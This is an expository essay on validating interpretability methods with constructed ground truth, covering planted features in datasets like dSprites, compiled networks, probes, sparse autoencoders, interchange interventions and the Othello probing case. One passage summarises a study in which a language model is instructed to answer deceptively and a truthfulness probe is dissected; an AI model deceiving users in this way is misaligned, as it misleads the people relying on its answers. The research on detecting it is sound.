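# Planted features and compiled networks as ground truth for interpretability claims

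## What a reference is and what construction makes known

Interpretability researchers study which properties of a neural network's input are encoded in its activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input), how they are encoded, and whether the output depends on that encoding. Training adjusts a network's weights automatically and doesn't produce a description of the resulting algorithm, so a researcher who reports that a network "has learned to detect squares" is making a claim about something nobody designed. To decide whether the claim is right, the researcher has to compare it with a reference. The reference might be a second network, or it might be constructed ground truth, which is a fact about data, activations or computation that is known because someone built it in.

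### Two features and one label

Suppose every input is a drawing of a shape with two yes-or-no features. Feature f1 is "the shape is a square" and f2 is "the shape lies in the left half". The label is y = f1 AND f2. Someone trains a label-only network, using the drawings and their labels but never supplying f1 or f2. The network reaches perfect accuracy, and someone else claims that it has learned f1 and f2.

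Three of the four combinations share the label 0, so the network can learn to label all four correctly without distinguishing a square on the right from a circle on the left.

One natural check is to train a second network to output f1 and f2 themselves (a component-trained network) and compare its internals with those of the first. But training only secures the second network's outputs. The researcher still has to find out where it keeps f1, and in what form, using the same methods whose reliability was in doubt. Those methods can give incompatible answers even for tiny networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR (one or the other but not both), which is small enough to try every candidate explanation in a fixed family. Many different sub-networks reproduced the behaviour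 without error. Two different algorithms each matched the internal states perfectly under intervention, and each fitted in several places. A second trained network would need interpreting too, and would face the same problem. Component-trained networks can also represent features unevenly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that an easy feature accounted for a much larger share of activation variance than a hard one computed equally well.

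### Three senses of having a feature

"The network has f1" can mean at least three things: that someone can decode f1 from the activations, that f1 has its own direction in activation space, or that the output causally depends on the network's internal representation of f1. Published definitions of "feature" also differ. Lampinen and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input, and its representation as whatever part of the activations varies with it, whether or not the network uses that part. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve "feature" for a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour.

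Four small networks for the AND task show how one sense can apply without another. The comparison covers only the last hidden layer and assumes that earlier layers have already computed f1 and f2 from the drawing. The four feature combinations are equally common, and all four networks label every drawing correctly.

| Network | Last hidden layer holds | Output is 1 when | Best linear decoding of f1 | Own direction for f1? | Output depends on this layer's f1? |
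|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | f1, f2 | f1 + f2 > 1.5 | 100% | yes | yes |
| Idle units | f1, f2, y | third unit > 0.5 | 100% | yes | no |
| Shared unit | f1 + 2·f2 | the unit > 2.5 | 75% | no | yes |
| Collapsed | y | the unit > 0.5 | 75% | no | no separate f1 left |

The decoding column assumes that a researcher uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a network's activations. For f1, the researcher runs many drawings through the network, records the layer's activations each time, and fits the probe to predict "square" or "not square". A linear probe predicts by comparing a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. In the shared-unit network, the single unit takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and f1 is 1 exactly when the value is odd. A linear probe is therefore right in 75% of cases, while a more flexible probe is right in all of them.

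The 75% for the collapsed network is harder to interpret, because guessing would score 50% and that layer holds only the label y. The label carries information about f1, since y = 1 guarantees a square and y = 0 makes a square less likely. A probe can therefore score well above chance on a network that has discarded f1. A common safeguard, the control task, trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts that score from the original. This detects a probe flexible enough to memorise noise, but it wouldn't detect the problem here, because the correlation between y and f1 is real.

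Trained networks show the same gap between what a probe can find and what the task needs. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to report whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They then inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. Because they had placed the c themselves, they knew it had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could predict from the activations whether a string contained one, well above chance. Shrinking the network lowered the probe's accuracy but not the accuracy on the main task, which suggests that spare capacity contributes to the effect. They did not intervene on the activations in that test, so the result directly concerns what the task needs, and what the output depends on can only be inferred. Decoding may not even require training. Lampinen and colleagues could decode the value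 of a single input unit from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A layer with d units maps each input to a point in d-dimensional space. A feature has its own direction when moving the point along one fixed line changes that feature and nothing else. Features have their own directions in the separate-units network but not in the shared-unit network, where adding 1 to the shared unit turns "circle on the right" into "square on the right", and adding 1 again gives "circle on the left".

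Interpretability researchers suspect that large networks hold more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere a little. For example, three features can share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on, the value along its own direction is 1 and the value along each of the other two is −½, which a unit that cuts off negative values turns into 0. When two are on together, the value along each of their directions is only ½. The arrangement works as long as features are seldom on together. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because single units can respond to several unrelated things without it.

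Researchers usually separate such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. That is, h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation vector, the columns of D are the directions, and most entries of z are zero. A successful SAE trained on points from the plane above would return the three directions. For an ordinary network, nobody knows how many directions there should be, so there is no known correct dictionary to compare with an SAE's 16,000 tidy-looking entries.

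### Causal dependence

To find out whether the output depends on a trace, a researcher has to change the trace and observe the output. An interchange intervention does this by replacing an internal activation on one input with its value on another. For example, a researcher could run the network on a square on the left, where the answer is 1, and copy in the f1 unit's value from a circle on the left. If that unit supplies f1 to the rest of the computation, the answer should become 0 AND 1, which is 0. This happens in the separate-units network. In the idle-units network the answer stays at 1, even though a probe on the same unit was perfect. In the shared-unit network a researcher can't test f1 alone, because any swap also changes which f2 value is copied in.

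The usual score is the share of swaps after which the output matches the prediction. It needs a baseline because even the idle f1 unit scores 75% over all sixteen pairings of feature combinations, since only four of the sixteen swaps should change the answer. A null result also needs careful interpretation. Barez and colleagues point out, for the related method of deleting a feature's trace, that behaviour may survive because a redundant copy elsewhere performs the same function.

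When several components matter, researchers study the circuit, the set of components and connections through which a network computes a given behaviour. In the last step of the separate-units network, the circuit is two units and their weights to the output, while in the idle-units network it is the third unit alone. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the term first meant connections between features and was later extended to connections between whole components of a language model, each of which may respond to several unrelated features. Circuits described at different levels of detail are therefore hard to compare, and even harder to judge right or wrong.

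In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in a language model without any ground truth for its features. They instructed the model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, broke the probe's direction into SAE features, and removed groups of them. Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's output flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On held-out statements the gap was narrower, at 12.2% against 8.5%. This is decent evidence, in one model at one layer, that a probe's direction mixes features the output depends on with others that merely correlate with them. But the features came from an SAE, and the experiment could not test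 whether the SAE had divided the activations correctly.

### Comparing two networks directly

Representational similarity measures how alike two networks' activations are overall, rather than feature by feature, on the same set of inputs. It is the obvious way to compare a label-only network with a component-trained one. A common measure is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment). If X and Y are the two networks' tables of activations, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero, linear CKA equals ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change when either network's activations are rotated, so two networks can score 1 even if none of their units match.

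The separate-units network holds exactly f1 and f2, so it serves as the reference. Compared with it, the idle-units network has a CKA score of 0.94, the shared-unit network 0.71 and the collapsed network 0.47. The idle-units network scores highest even though its output doesn't depend on the f1 unit at all, while a network whose output does depend on f1 scores much lower. This is possible because CKA measures shared variation in a layer, regardless of how the rest of the network uses it. A high score would therefore support the claim that the AND network "learned f1 and f2" in the first sense, but would give very little evidence about the third.

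### A microprocessor as a test case

Neuroscience has had this problem for longer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried the field's methods on a system whose workings were already known, the MOS 6502 chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulation accurate down to each of the chip's 3,510 transistors and treated three video games as its "behaviours".

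Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time. Of these removals, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped every game from starting. Some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, because that game happened to need a simple function, such as addition, while it started up. A careless reader might wrongly conclude that those transistors are specific to that game. Other transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they showed had no direct relation to it. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six signals recovered some real variables, including the chip's clock, but did not bring them closer to understanding how the chip processes information.

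The first result is also a reason for caution about the causal sense. Removing a part can show that the behaviour needs it and still lead to a wrong description of what the part does. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, and they recorded the chip only while it loaded the games. They proposed only that methods should first work on complex man-made systems. Researchers who study neural networks are better placed than neuroscientists to follow this proposal, because the systems they build for testing can also be neural networks.

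### What each construction fixes

There are three places to build the known fact in.

The simplest construction fixes only the data. A program draws f1 and f2 at random, renders the drawing and computes the label. Shape and position are then generating factors, as they are in dSprites, a public set of rendered shapes. The researcher knows the value of every factor for every image and how each one relates to the label, and can plant a useless feature such as the random c to see how often a method raises a false alarm. This knowledge doesn't extend to what the network computes. Work on explanation methods, which score how much each input feature mattered to a prediction, has the same limit. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) contrasts benchmarks in which the data recipe fixes the relevant features with benchmarks that establish relevance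 by altering parts of the input and observing the model's predictions. A recipe determines which features matter to the label, but a particular trained network may predict the label in some other way.

In a second construction, the researcher generates activations directly, without a network. The researcher picks directions d1, d2 and so on, decides which features are on for each sample, and adds them up: h = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …, possibly with noise. The directions form a planted dictionary, and the researcher can check whether an SAE trained on the samples recovers them. Causal tests are impossible because there is no output, and real activations may not have this form.

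The third fixes the computation. For AND, a researcher can do this by hand with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. For longer programs, a compiler can write the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Alternatively, a researcher can train a network under extra constraints that push chosen units into chosen roles. The weights then come from training, as in an ordinary network, but the guarantee about the computation is weaker.

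| Construction | Known because someone built it in | Stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Data with generating factors | Each factor's value on every input, and its relation to the label | Whether and how a trained network stores or uses the factor |
| Activations with a planted dictionary | Every direction, and which features are on in each sample | Whether trained networks' activations look like this; anything about use |
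| Compiled network | The algorithm, and where each variable sits | Whether training would ever produce such weights |
| Network trained to carry out a circuit | The intended algorithm and the units assigned to it | Whether other paths in the network also contribute |
| Component-trained network, for comparison | The features it was trained to output | Where and in what form it holds them |

The rows line up roughly with the three senses. Known factors supply correct answers for a probe, known directions supply them for an SAE, and only a known computation can show that a method has found the parts an output depends on. The constructed cases test the method, not the label-only network whose features were in dispute. A researcher who applies the method to that network assumes that it behaves there as it did on the constructed case. This assumption is probably weakest for compiled networks,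 where the ground truth is most complete. Lindner and colleagues describe their examples as not necessarily realistic, but maintain that training could in principle produce such weights.

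## Datasets whose generating factors are known

Researchers built the best-known datasets with known generating factors to study disentanglement, the attempt to learn a representation in which each factor has its own coordinate. These datasets are also useful for studying what a network trained only on labels has learned, because researchers can define a label from the factors and then look for those factors inside the network.

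### dSprites, 3DShapes and MPI3D

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains noiseless 64 by 64 pixel images of a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, varying in size, orientation and position. Colour is nominally a sixth factor, but it never changes. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) takes the same approach to a solid object with a floor and a wall, and varies the hue of all three. In both datasets, every combination of factor values appears exactly once.

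| Dataset | Factors, with the number of values of each | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, size 6, orientation 40, x position 32, y position 32 | 737,280 |
| 3DShapes | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, size 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | object colour 6, object shape 6, object size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm joints 40 each | 1,036,800 in each version |

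*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D, which contains photographs of 3D-printed objects that a robot arm held in front of cameras, covering every combination of the factors. Two further versions simulate the same scenes, one realistically and one crudely. In a first experiment with 270 trained models, representations learned on simulated images worked rather poorly on the photographs. Simulation was more useful for choosing a method and its settings. On the photographs, choices based on results from the realistic simulation beat random ones 72% of the time, and choices based on the crude simulation did so 78% of the time. A crude simulation may therefore be good enough for comparing methods, even if the features learned from it don't carry over to photographs.

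### From factors to a label

dSprites and 3DShapes have no task of their own, so a researcher who wants a label has to write a rule for it. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models*, combined two or three factors at a time. A categorical factor had to equal a given value, a continuous one had to fall on a given side of a threshold, and the label was 1 only if every condition held.

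One of their tasks is "heart AND left half". A third of the images show a heart. The 32 horizontal positions run in equal steps from 0 to 1, and 16 of them are at or below 0.5, so half the images satisfy the second condition. The share of positives is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or 122,880 images.

| Combination | Label | Share of the full grid | Share after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, left | 1 | 1/6 | 50% |
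| Heart, right | 0 | 1/6 | 10% |
| Other shape, left | 0 | 1/3 | 20% |
| Other shape, right | 0 | 1/3 | 20% |

On the full grid, a network that always answers 0 is right 83% of the time. A network that answers 1 for every heart, regardless of position, is also right 83% of the time, because it is wrong only on hearts on the right. An accuracy of 83% therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned half the rule or nothing.

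Sinha and colleagues balanced their classes, which removes that problem but introduces a correlation between the factors. The last column of the table shows the results when negatives are discarded at random to balance the classes. Answering 1 for every heart now scores 90%, and always answering 0 scores 50%. But "heart" and "left", which were independent on the full grid, now have a correlation of 0.36. A probe applied to a network that encodes only position could predict "heart" correctly 70% of the time, against 60% for always guessing the more common answer. It is safer to balance the data only for training the network, and to fit and score probes on the full grid.

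Each added condition also shrinks the positive class. "Heart AND top half AND size at least 0.7" matches 1/9 of the images, since four of the six sizes qualify. "Ellipse AND right half AND size at most 0.5" matches 1/36, because only the smallest size qualifies. Sinha and colleagues dropped tasks that would have left very little training data.

The code determines the labels, and a verbal description of its rule can be wrong. In the task list of Sinha and colleagues, that last condition is named "Left small Square", although elsewhere the list uses the same shape code for ellipses and the same position threshold for the right side. Another task, named "Big right rotated", requires the smallest size. These may only be slips in the table, but a researcher who relied on the names would score a probe for "big" against the smallest sprites in the dataset.

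### What the full grid allows

When every combination of factor values appears once, no factor carries any information about another. Suppose the label is "heart AND left half" and a probe can decode the sprite's size from the last hidden layer. Size is independent of shape, position and label, so the activations must contain information about size itself. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, found that when networks were trained only on labels, factors became harder to decode the less the label depended on them.

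A researcher can also introduce a correlation on purpose by sampling some combinations of factors more often than others. *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) describes a version of dSprites in which the other factors depend on shape. Squares occur only at positions between 0.5 and 0.95 on both axes, while ellipses cluster around the centre and rotate by at most 90 degrees. A network trained on that version could rule out "square" for anything in the left half without using its outline. Because the researcher chose the correlation, they know its strength and can vary it without changing the images themselves.

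Held-out combinations of factors separate a rule from its shortcut. If the label is "heart AND left half" and the training data omits all hearts on the right, "heart" alone predicts the label. The rule and the shortcut agree on every training image but disagree on all 122,880 held-out images, where the rule gives 0 and the shortcut gives 1. Removing the other shapes on the left instead makes "left" a perfect shortcut. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) uses dSprites to study which cue networks pick up, and adds four colours, for a total of 2,949,120 images.

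Nothing in the training data favours the conjunction over the shortcut, so it would be odd to call the shortcut a mistake. The test also measures only outputs. A network that answers 1 for every held-out heart may still encode position in its activations, and one that answers 0 may compute the conjunction in many different ways.

### Labels that the image does not determine

A recorded factor value is correct by construction, but it can't always be recovered from the image. In dSprites, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so an upright square could have been drawn with the orientation set to 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. An ellipse looks the same after a half turn, while a heart needs a full turn. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) describes orientation in dSprites as a cyclic factor whose period depends on the shape. In the pairs of factors tested there, a standard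 disentanglement model recovered orientation worst.

Matthey and colleagues state that they chose the factor values so that all the images differ. This is hard to reconcile with a description of the orientations as 40 equally spaced values from 0 to 360 degrees. If both endpoints are included, the first and last orientations give the same picture for every shape. Apart from that pair, the spacing avoids exact repeats, but some images of the square nearly match. One step is 360/39, or about 9.2 degrees, so a quarter turn is 9.75 steps and falls between two grid values. Ten steps make 92.3 degrees, and a square rotated by 92.3 degrees looks the same as one rotated by 2.3 degrees.

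Squares that look almost the same can therefore have very different orientation labels. Squares that appear rotated by 0, 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9 degrees are labelled 0, 92, 185 and 277, and the next one is labelled 9. To recover the label, a network would have to distinguish rotations 2.3 degrees apart in an image 64 pixels wide, then map each apparent rotation to its label. If a probe fails to predict the label, that is no reason to think the network ignores the square's angle.

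*Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE* (2022) describes a model that estimates each sprite's rotation without labels, and plots the estimates against the recorded values separately for squares, ellipses and hearts. The plots show the symmetries of the shapes. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so an estimate that is off by exactly that much still fits the image, even though it differs from the rotation the program used.

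Researchers have repaired the orientation label in different ways. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) keeps only orientations from 0 to 90 degrees, which leaves 184,320 images. This also removes most orientations of the heart, which were never ambiguous. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* keeps all the images and gives equivalent orientations the same label. MPI3D avoids the ambiguity even though its objects are also symmetrical, because the arm holds them so that the axes of symmetry never line up with the joints, and each joint's angle stays visible in the photograph.

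Hue causes a related difficulty because hues form a circle. 3DShapes records them as numbers between 0 and 1, so neighbouring reds at opposite ends of the scale have very different numbers. A label such as "floor hue at most 0.5", which Sinha and colleagues used, therefore has two boundaries, one at 0.5 and another in the reds.

The numerical coding can also make a good representation look mediocre. Suppose a network stores hue h perfectly as a point on a circle, with cos 2πh in one unit and sin 2πh in another. If all hues are equally common, the best linear prediction of the number h from these two units is 1/2 − sin(2πh)/π. Its R², the share of the variance in h that it explains, is 6/π², about 0.61. A researcher might then wrongly report that the network had learned hue only partially. *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each hue two coordinates and testing whether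 the pair captures it.

### Different coordinates for the same images

Even when an image determines every factor, the recorded factors are only one of many ways to describe it. If the positions in dSprites are numbered from 0 to 31 along each axis, y could be replaced with s, the remainder when x + y is divided by 32. Every pair of x and s occurs equally often, so the two are independent, and a program given x and s instead of x and y could draw exactly the same 737,280 images. The images alone therefore don't establish that y is the real factor and s an artificial one. People prefer y because s jumps from 31 back to 0 partway across the picture, but this preference depends on an assumption about which descriptions are natural.

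In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that smooth alternatives also exist for continuous factors. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more independent factors with density p(z) = p(z₁)·…·p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z (formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere).

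The result is easy to check for two normally distributed factors. If z₁ and z₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, so are u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, which are z₁ and z₂ rotated by 45 degrees. For other distributions, one can convert each factor to a normal one by matching percentiles, rotate, and convert back. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), which treats the result at greater length, notes that it also covers uniform factors.

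To see why this is impossible, suppose a program g draws the image g(z). A second program could take f(z), convert it back to z and draw the same image. Both programs produce the same images with the same frequencies, so a learning method that receives only images must return the same representation for both. If that representation separates the coordinates of z, it mixes the coordinates of f(z). No method can therefore separate the coordinates for both programs, and the images aren't enough to determine which program produced them.

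Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs assumptions about the model and the data, not that it is hopeless in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six unsupervised methods with six settings each and 50 random seeds on seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without access to the true factors, which is a fair argument for having datasets where those factors are known.

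The theorem does not cover a label-only network, because such a network receives labels as well as images. Training on the label "heart AND left half" encourages the network to separate left from right, but not to store x on its own. The network could store x + y and x − y in two units without losing any information. A linear probe would then recover x perfectly from those two units, but comparing units with factors one at a time would reveal no unit for x.

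Whether a network "has" x can thus depend on the kind of score. *Variance Fingerprints* reports two kinds of score for dSprites, one for how well single coordinates line up with single factors and one for how well the whole representation predicts the factors. Only the second kind can stay unchanged when the coordinates are rotated. *DSReg* (2026) uses a score of that kind as a ceiling. On dSprites restricted to a quarter turn, a linear prediction from its encoder's whole output explained about 53% of the variance in the factors, and no choice of axes could have raised that figure. A low alignment score there would partly reflect information missing from the encoder's output, at least in linear form, as well as a poor choice of coordinates.

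### The Othello board

The choice of coordinates misled researchers in a well-known case outside vision, which involved the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The list of moves determines the board, so a researcher can train a transformer on move lists alone and still compute the exact board for every position.

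In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on sequences of Othello moves to predict legal next moves. They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, linear probes were right about 80% of the time, only slightly better than the roughly 75% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reached about 98%. The natural conclusion was that the network had computed the state of the board but stored it in a non-linear form.

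*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed only the labels, replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" (the discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's discs). Linear probes then reached about 99% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues also moved the activations along the directions they had found, to turn a disc from "yours" to "mine". The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, which shows that its output depends on those directions.

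The earlier linear probes did so badly because they could not multiply two variables. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. No weighted sum of m and t can reproduce that product, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, as with XOR. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why it succeeded. If the researchers had probed only positions with Black to move, "black" and "mine" would have been the same label and the problem would not have appeared.

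The rules of Othello completely determine the board, so the only error was assuming that the network would represent each disc by its colour. Classifying discs as "mine" or "yours" is arguably more useful for predicting moves, because the same rule about which discs can be turned over then applies to both players. A researcher who relied on linear probes with colour labels would have wrongly concluded that the network barely represented the board.

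Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models of different designs on the game in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a move-predicting network to output the board, and found that its wrong boards often still allowed the right set of next moves. This suggests that a network trained on moves may rely mainly on the aspects of the board that affect the next move, even when a probe can recover all of it. The result doesn't contradict the probe results, since a probe and a fine-tuned network can draw on different information.

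## What label-only networks learn on tasks with planted features

When a researcher probes a label-only network for the factors behind its label, some of the probe's accuracy may come from the label itself, and some may have been achievable before training.

### What a probe has to beat

If y = f1 AND f2, where f1 and f2 are independent and each is 1 half the time, the label alone is enough to predict f1 with 75% accuracy, as the collapsed network showed. If instead y = f1 XOR f2, both values of f1 are equally likely whatever the label, so the label predicts f1 with 50% accuracy.

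A score of 75% therefore proves little about an AND network, but on an XOR network it means the layer distinguishes between inputs with the same label.

The table gives this baseline for several rules, including the dSprites task "heart AND left half". The last column shows how much information the label gives about the feature, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

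| Rule for the label | Feature to predict | Always guessing the more common value | Knowing only the label | Bits about the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 AND f2 | f1 | 50% | 75% | 0.31 |
| f1 AND f2 AND f3 | f1 | 50% | 62.5% | 0.14 |
| f1 XOR f2 | f1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Heart AND left half, full grid | heart | 67% | 83% | 0.32 |
| Heart AND left half, balanced classes | heart | 60% | 90% | 0.61 |

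Choosing better test images can lower the baseline for AND to 50%. If f1 is "square" and f2 is "left half", the researcher can test the probe for f1 on only the shapes on the right. Squares and circles there have the same label and the same value of f2, so the probe will be right about half the time if the layer holds only the label or only f2. Shapes on the left don't work for this test because f1 and the label are identical there.

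A network can compute the label perfectly even when probes recover its input features with well below 100% accuracy. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) sketch two small networks that compute XOR. One has a hidden unit for "both features are on" and another for "at least one is on". The other has one unit for "only f1 is on" and one for "only f2 is on". The first network's hidden activations are the same whichever feature is on alone, and the second's are the same for "both" and "neither". No probe on either hidden layer can predict f1 more than 75% of the time, yet both networks always give the correct label. As Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation biases*, such solutions discard different information, so neither layer's activations can be fully recovered from the other's.

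The second baseline is the same network before training, since random weights can leave much of the input decodable. In *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network on pairs of independently chosen handwritten digits, supplying only the label of the left-hand digit. A linear classifier could identify the right-hand digit with 84.3% accuracy from the network's activations before training, but only 67.9% afterwards, so training had made that digit harder to decode. Without the untrained baseline, the 67.9% could easily be mistaken for evidence that the network had learned to recognise both digits, because chance is about 10%.

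A result therefore has to beat both baselines to support the claim that training built a feature into a layer. If it beats only the label baseline, the layer carries information about the feature, but that information may be left over from the input.

### Shapes, textures and colours

Hermann and Lampinen used this before-and-after comparison on two sets of images. Each Navon image is a large letter made of small copies of a different letter, so the large letter is the "shape" and the small one the "texture". The set has 650 pairings in five positions each, or 3,250 images. Each Trifeature image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. This set has 100 versions of every combination, or 100,000 images.

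Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one target feature while the others varied independently of it. The validation images contained values of the other features that were absent from training. For example, a network trained to name colours might be tested on squares and circles without having seen either shape in training. They then froze each network and fitted linear probes to its upper layers.

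Probes could decode every feature from the untrained networks with above-chance accuracy. Colour was the easiest, followed by shape and then texture. Probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. On the Navon images, they decoded both shape and texture from the same AlexNet layer with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%.

Training made the target feature easier to decode unless decoding accuracy was already at ceiling. The other features became harder to decode, though probes still recovered them above chance. The features were independent in the images used for probing, so the best explanation is that training reduced the information about the other features that came from the input but did not remove all of it.

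In a second experiment, two features predicted the label equally well. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could classify the images by either shape or colour. Hermann and Lampinen again used images with independent features for the probes.

The networks encoded one feature more strongly than the other. When colour and shape both predicted the label, probes recovered colour almost perfectly from AlexNet, and shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted the label, probes recovered shape better than texture. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. In some layers, the less decodable feature was harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

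The order matches the one found before training, so an untrained network may let us predict, with little compute, which feature training will favour. The evidence covers only three features and two pairings, so its support for a general rule is modest.

Hermann and Lampinen also varied how often a second feature agreed with a target feature that always predicted the label. The second feature's decodability mostly stayed at or below its level in the untrained network, and rose slightly above it only at 90% agreement. Correlation with the label is evidently not enough for training to make a feature more decodable when a more predictive one is available.

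### An easy feature against an XOR feature

In the image experiments, at least one feature always predicted the label. Hermann and Lampinen next used 32-bit inputs in which either feature could disagree with the label. The easy feature can be extracted from the first 16 bits by a single linear layer, and the hard feature is the XOR of two of the other 16. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature agreed between 50% and 100% of the time. The researchers trained five-layer networks on 256 examples, then measured how much each network relied on one feature by testing it on inputs where the other was uninformative.

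When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the networks relied on the XOR feature. But they switched to the easy feature before it had become an equally good predictor. At 80% agreement, they already relied on it more than on the XOR feature.

This choice lowered accuracy. Because the two features erred independently, the best rule is to follow the XOR feature even when the easy feature disagrees, which gives 90% accuracy. Following the easy feature alone gives only 80%.

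Probes recovered the XOR feature reliably only from networks that were using it. A linear probe could have missed a feature stored in non-linear form, as happened with the colours of Othello discs. Hermann and Lampinen therefore also fitted probes with a hidden layer of 64 units, using 2,048 examples, but these did only slightly better.

Probes could still recover the value of a single input bit with about 80% accuracy, even when the bit was in the half of the input that the network had no reason to use. This is compatible with the XOR being nearly unreadable, because moderate errors on the two relevant bits combine into a larger error on their XOR. If a probe recovered each bit 80% of the time, with independent errors, combining its guesses would give the right XOR in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases.

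The result also depends on when during training the researcher measures it. In one set of runs, the easy feature agreed with the label only 65% of the time. Probes could decode it with about 75% accuracy before training. Early in training, both probe accuracy and the network's use of the feature rose sharply, then fell later as the network learned the XOR feature.

Lampinen and colleagues later studied a network that computed an easy and a hard feature equally well, and found that the easy one explained more than half the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A small share of variance therefore doesn't show that a network has failed to learn a feature. The failure of non-linear probes in the 2020 experiment is better evidence that a feature is absent, because the probes tested for it directly.

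### Hidden structure that labels can reveal

Networks trained only on labels can also recover features they were not given. The clearest case is the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial classification tasks from *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, by Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023). Each class expands into a short string of high-level symbols, each of which expands into a string of lower-level symbols, and so on. Every symbol has several equivalent expansions, called synonyms.

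For example, suppose class 1 can expand to PQ or QR, and class 2 to PR or RP. P can then expand to ab or cc, Q to ba or ac, and R to bb or ca. The strings abba and ccac both come from PQ, so they belong to class 1, while abca comes from PR and belongs to class 2. The network receives only the final string and its class, but working out the hidden symbols P, Q and R would make the problem much shorter. Replacing an ab that came from P with cc never changes the class, because both are expansions of P.

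In the full model, a program draws the rules at random. There are n classes and L levels of expansion. Each symbol expands into one of m synonymous strings of s symbols, and no string has two possible parents. The final input has d = s^L symbols, and the number of possible inputs is n·m^((d−1)/(s−1)), which grows exponentially with d.

To find out whether a network had discovered the synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped them and measured the effect on its activations. If f(x) is a layer's activation vector for input x, x′ is the same input with its synonyms replaced at random, and z is an unrelated input, the sensitivity is

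S = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² / average of ‖f(x) − f(z)‖².

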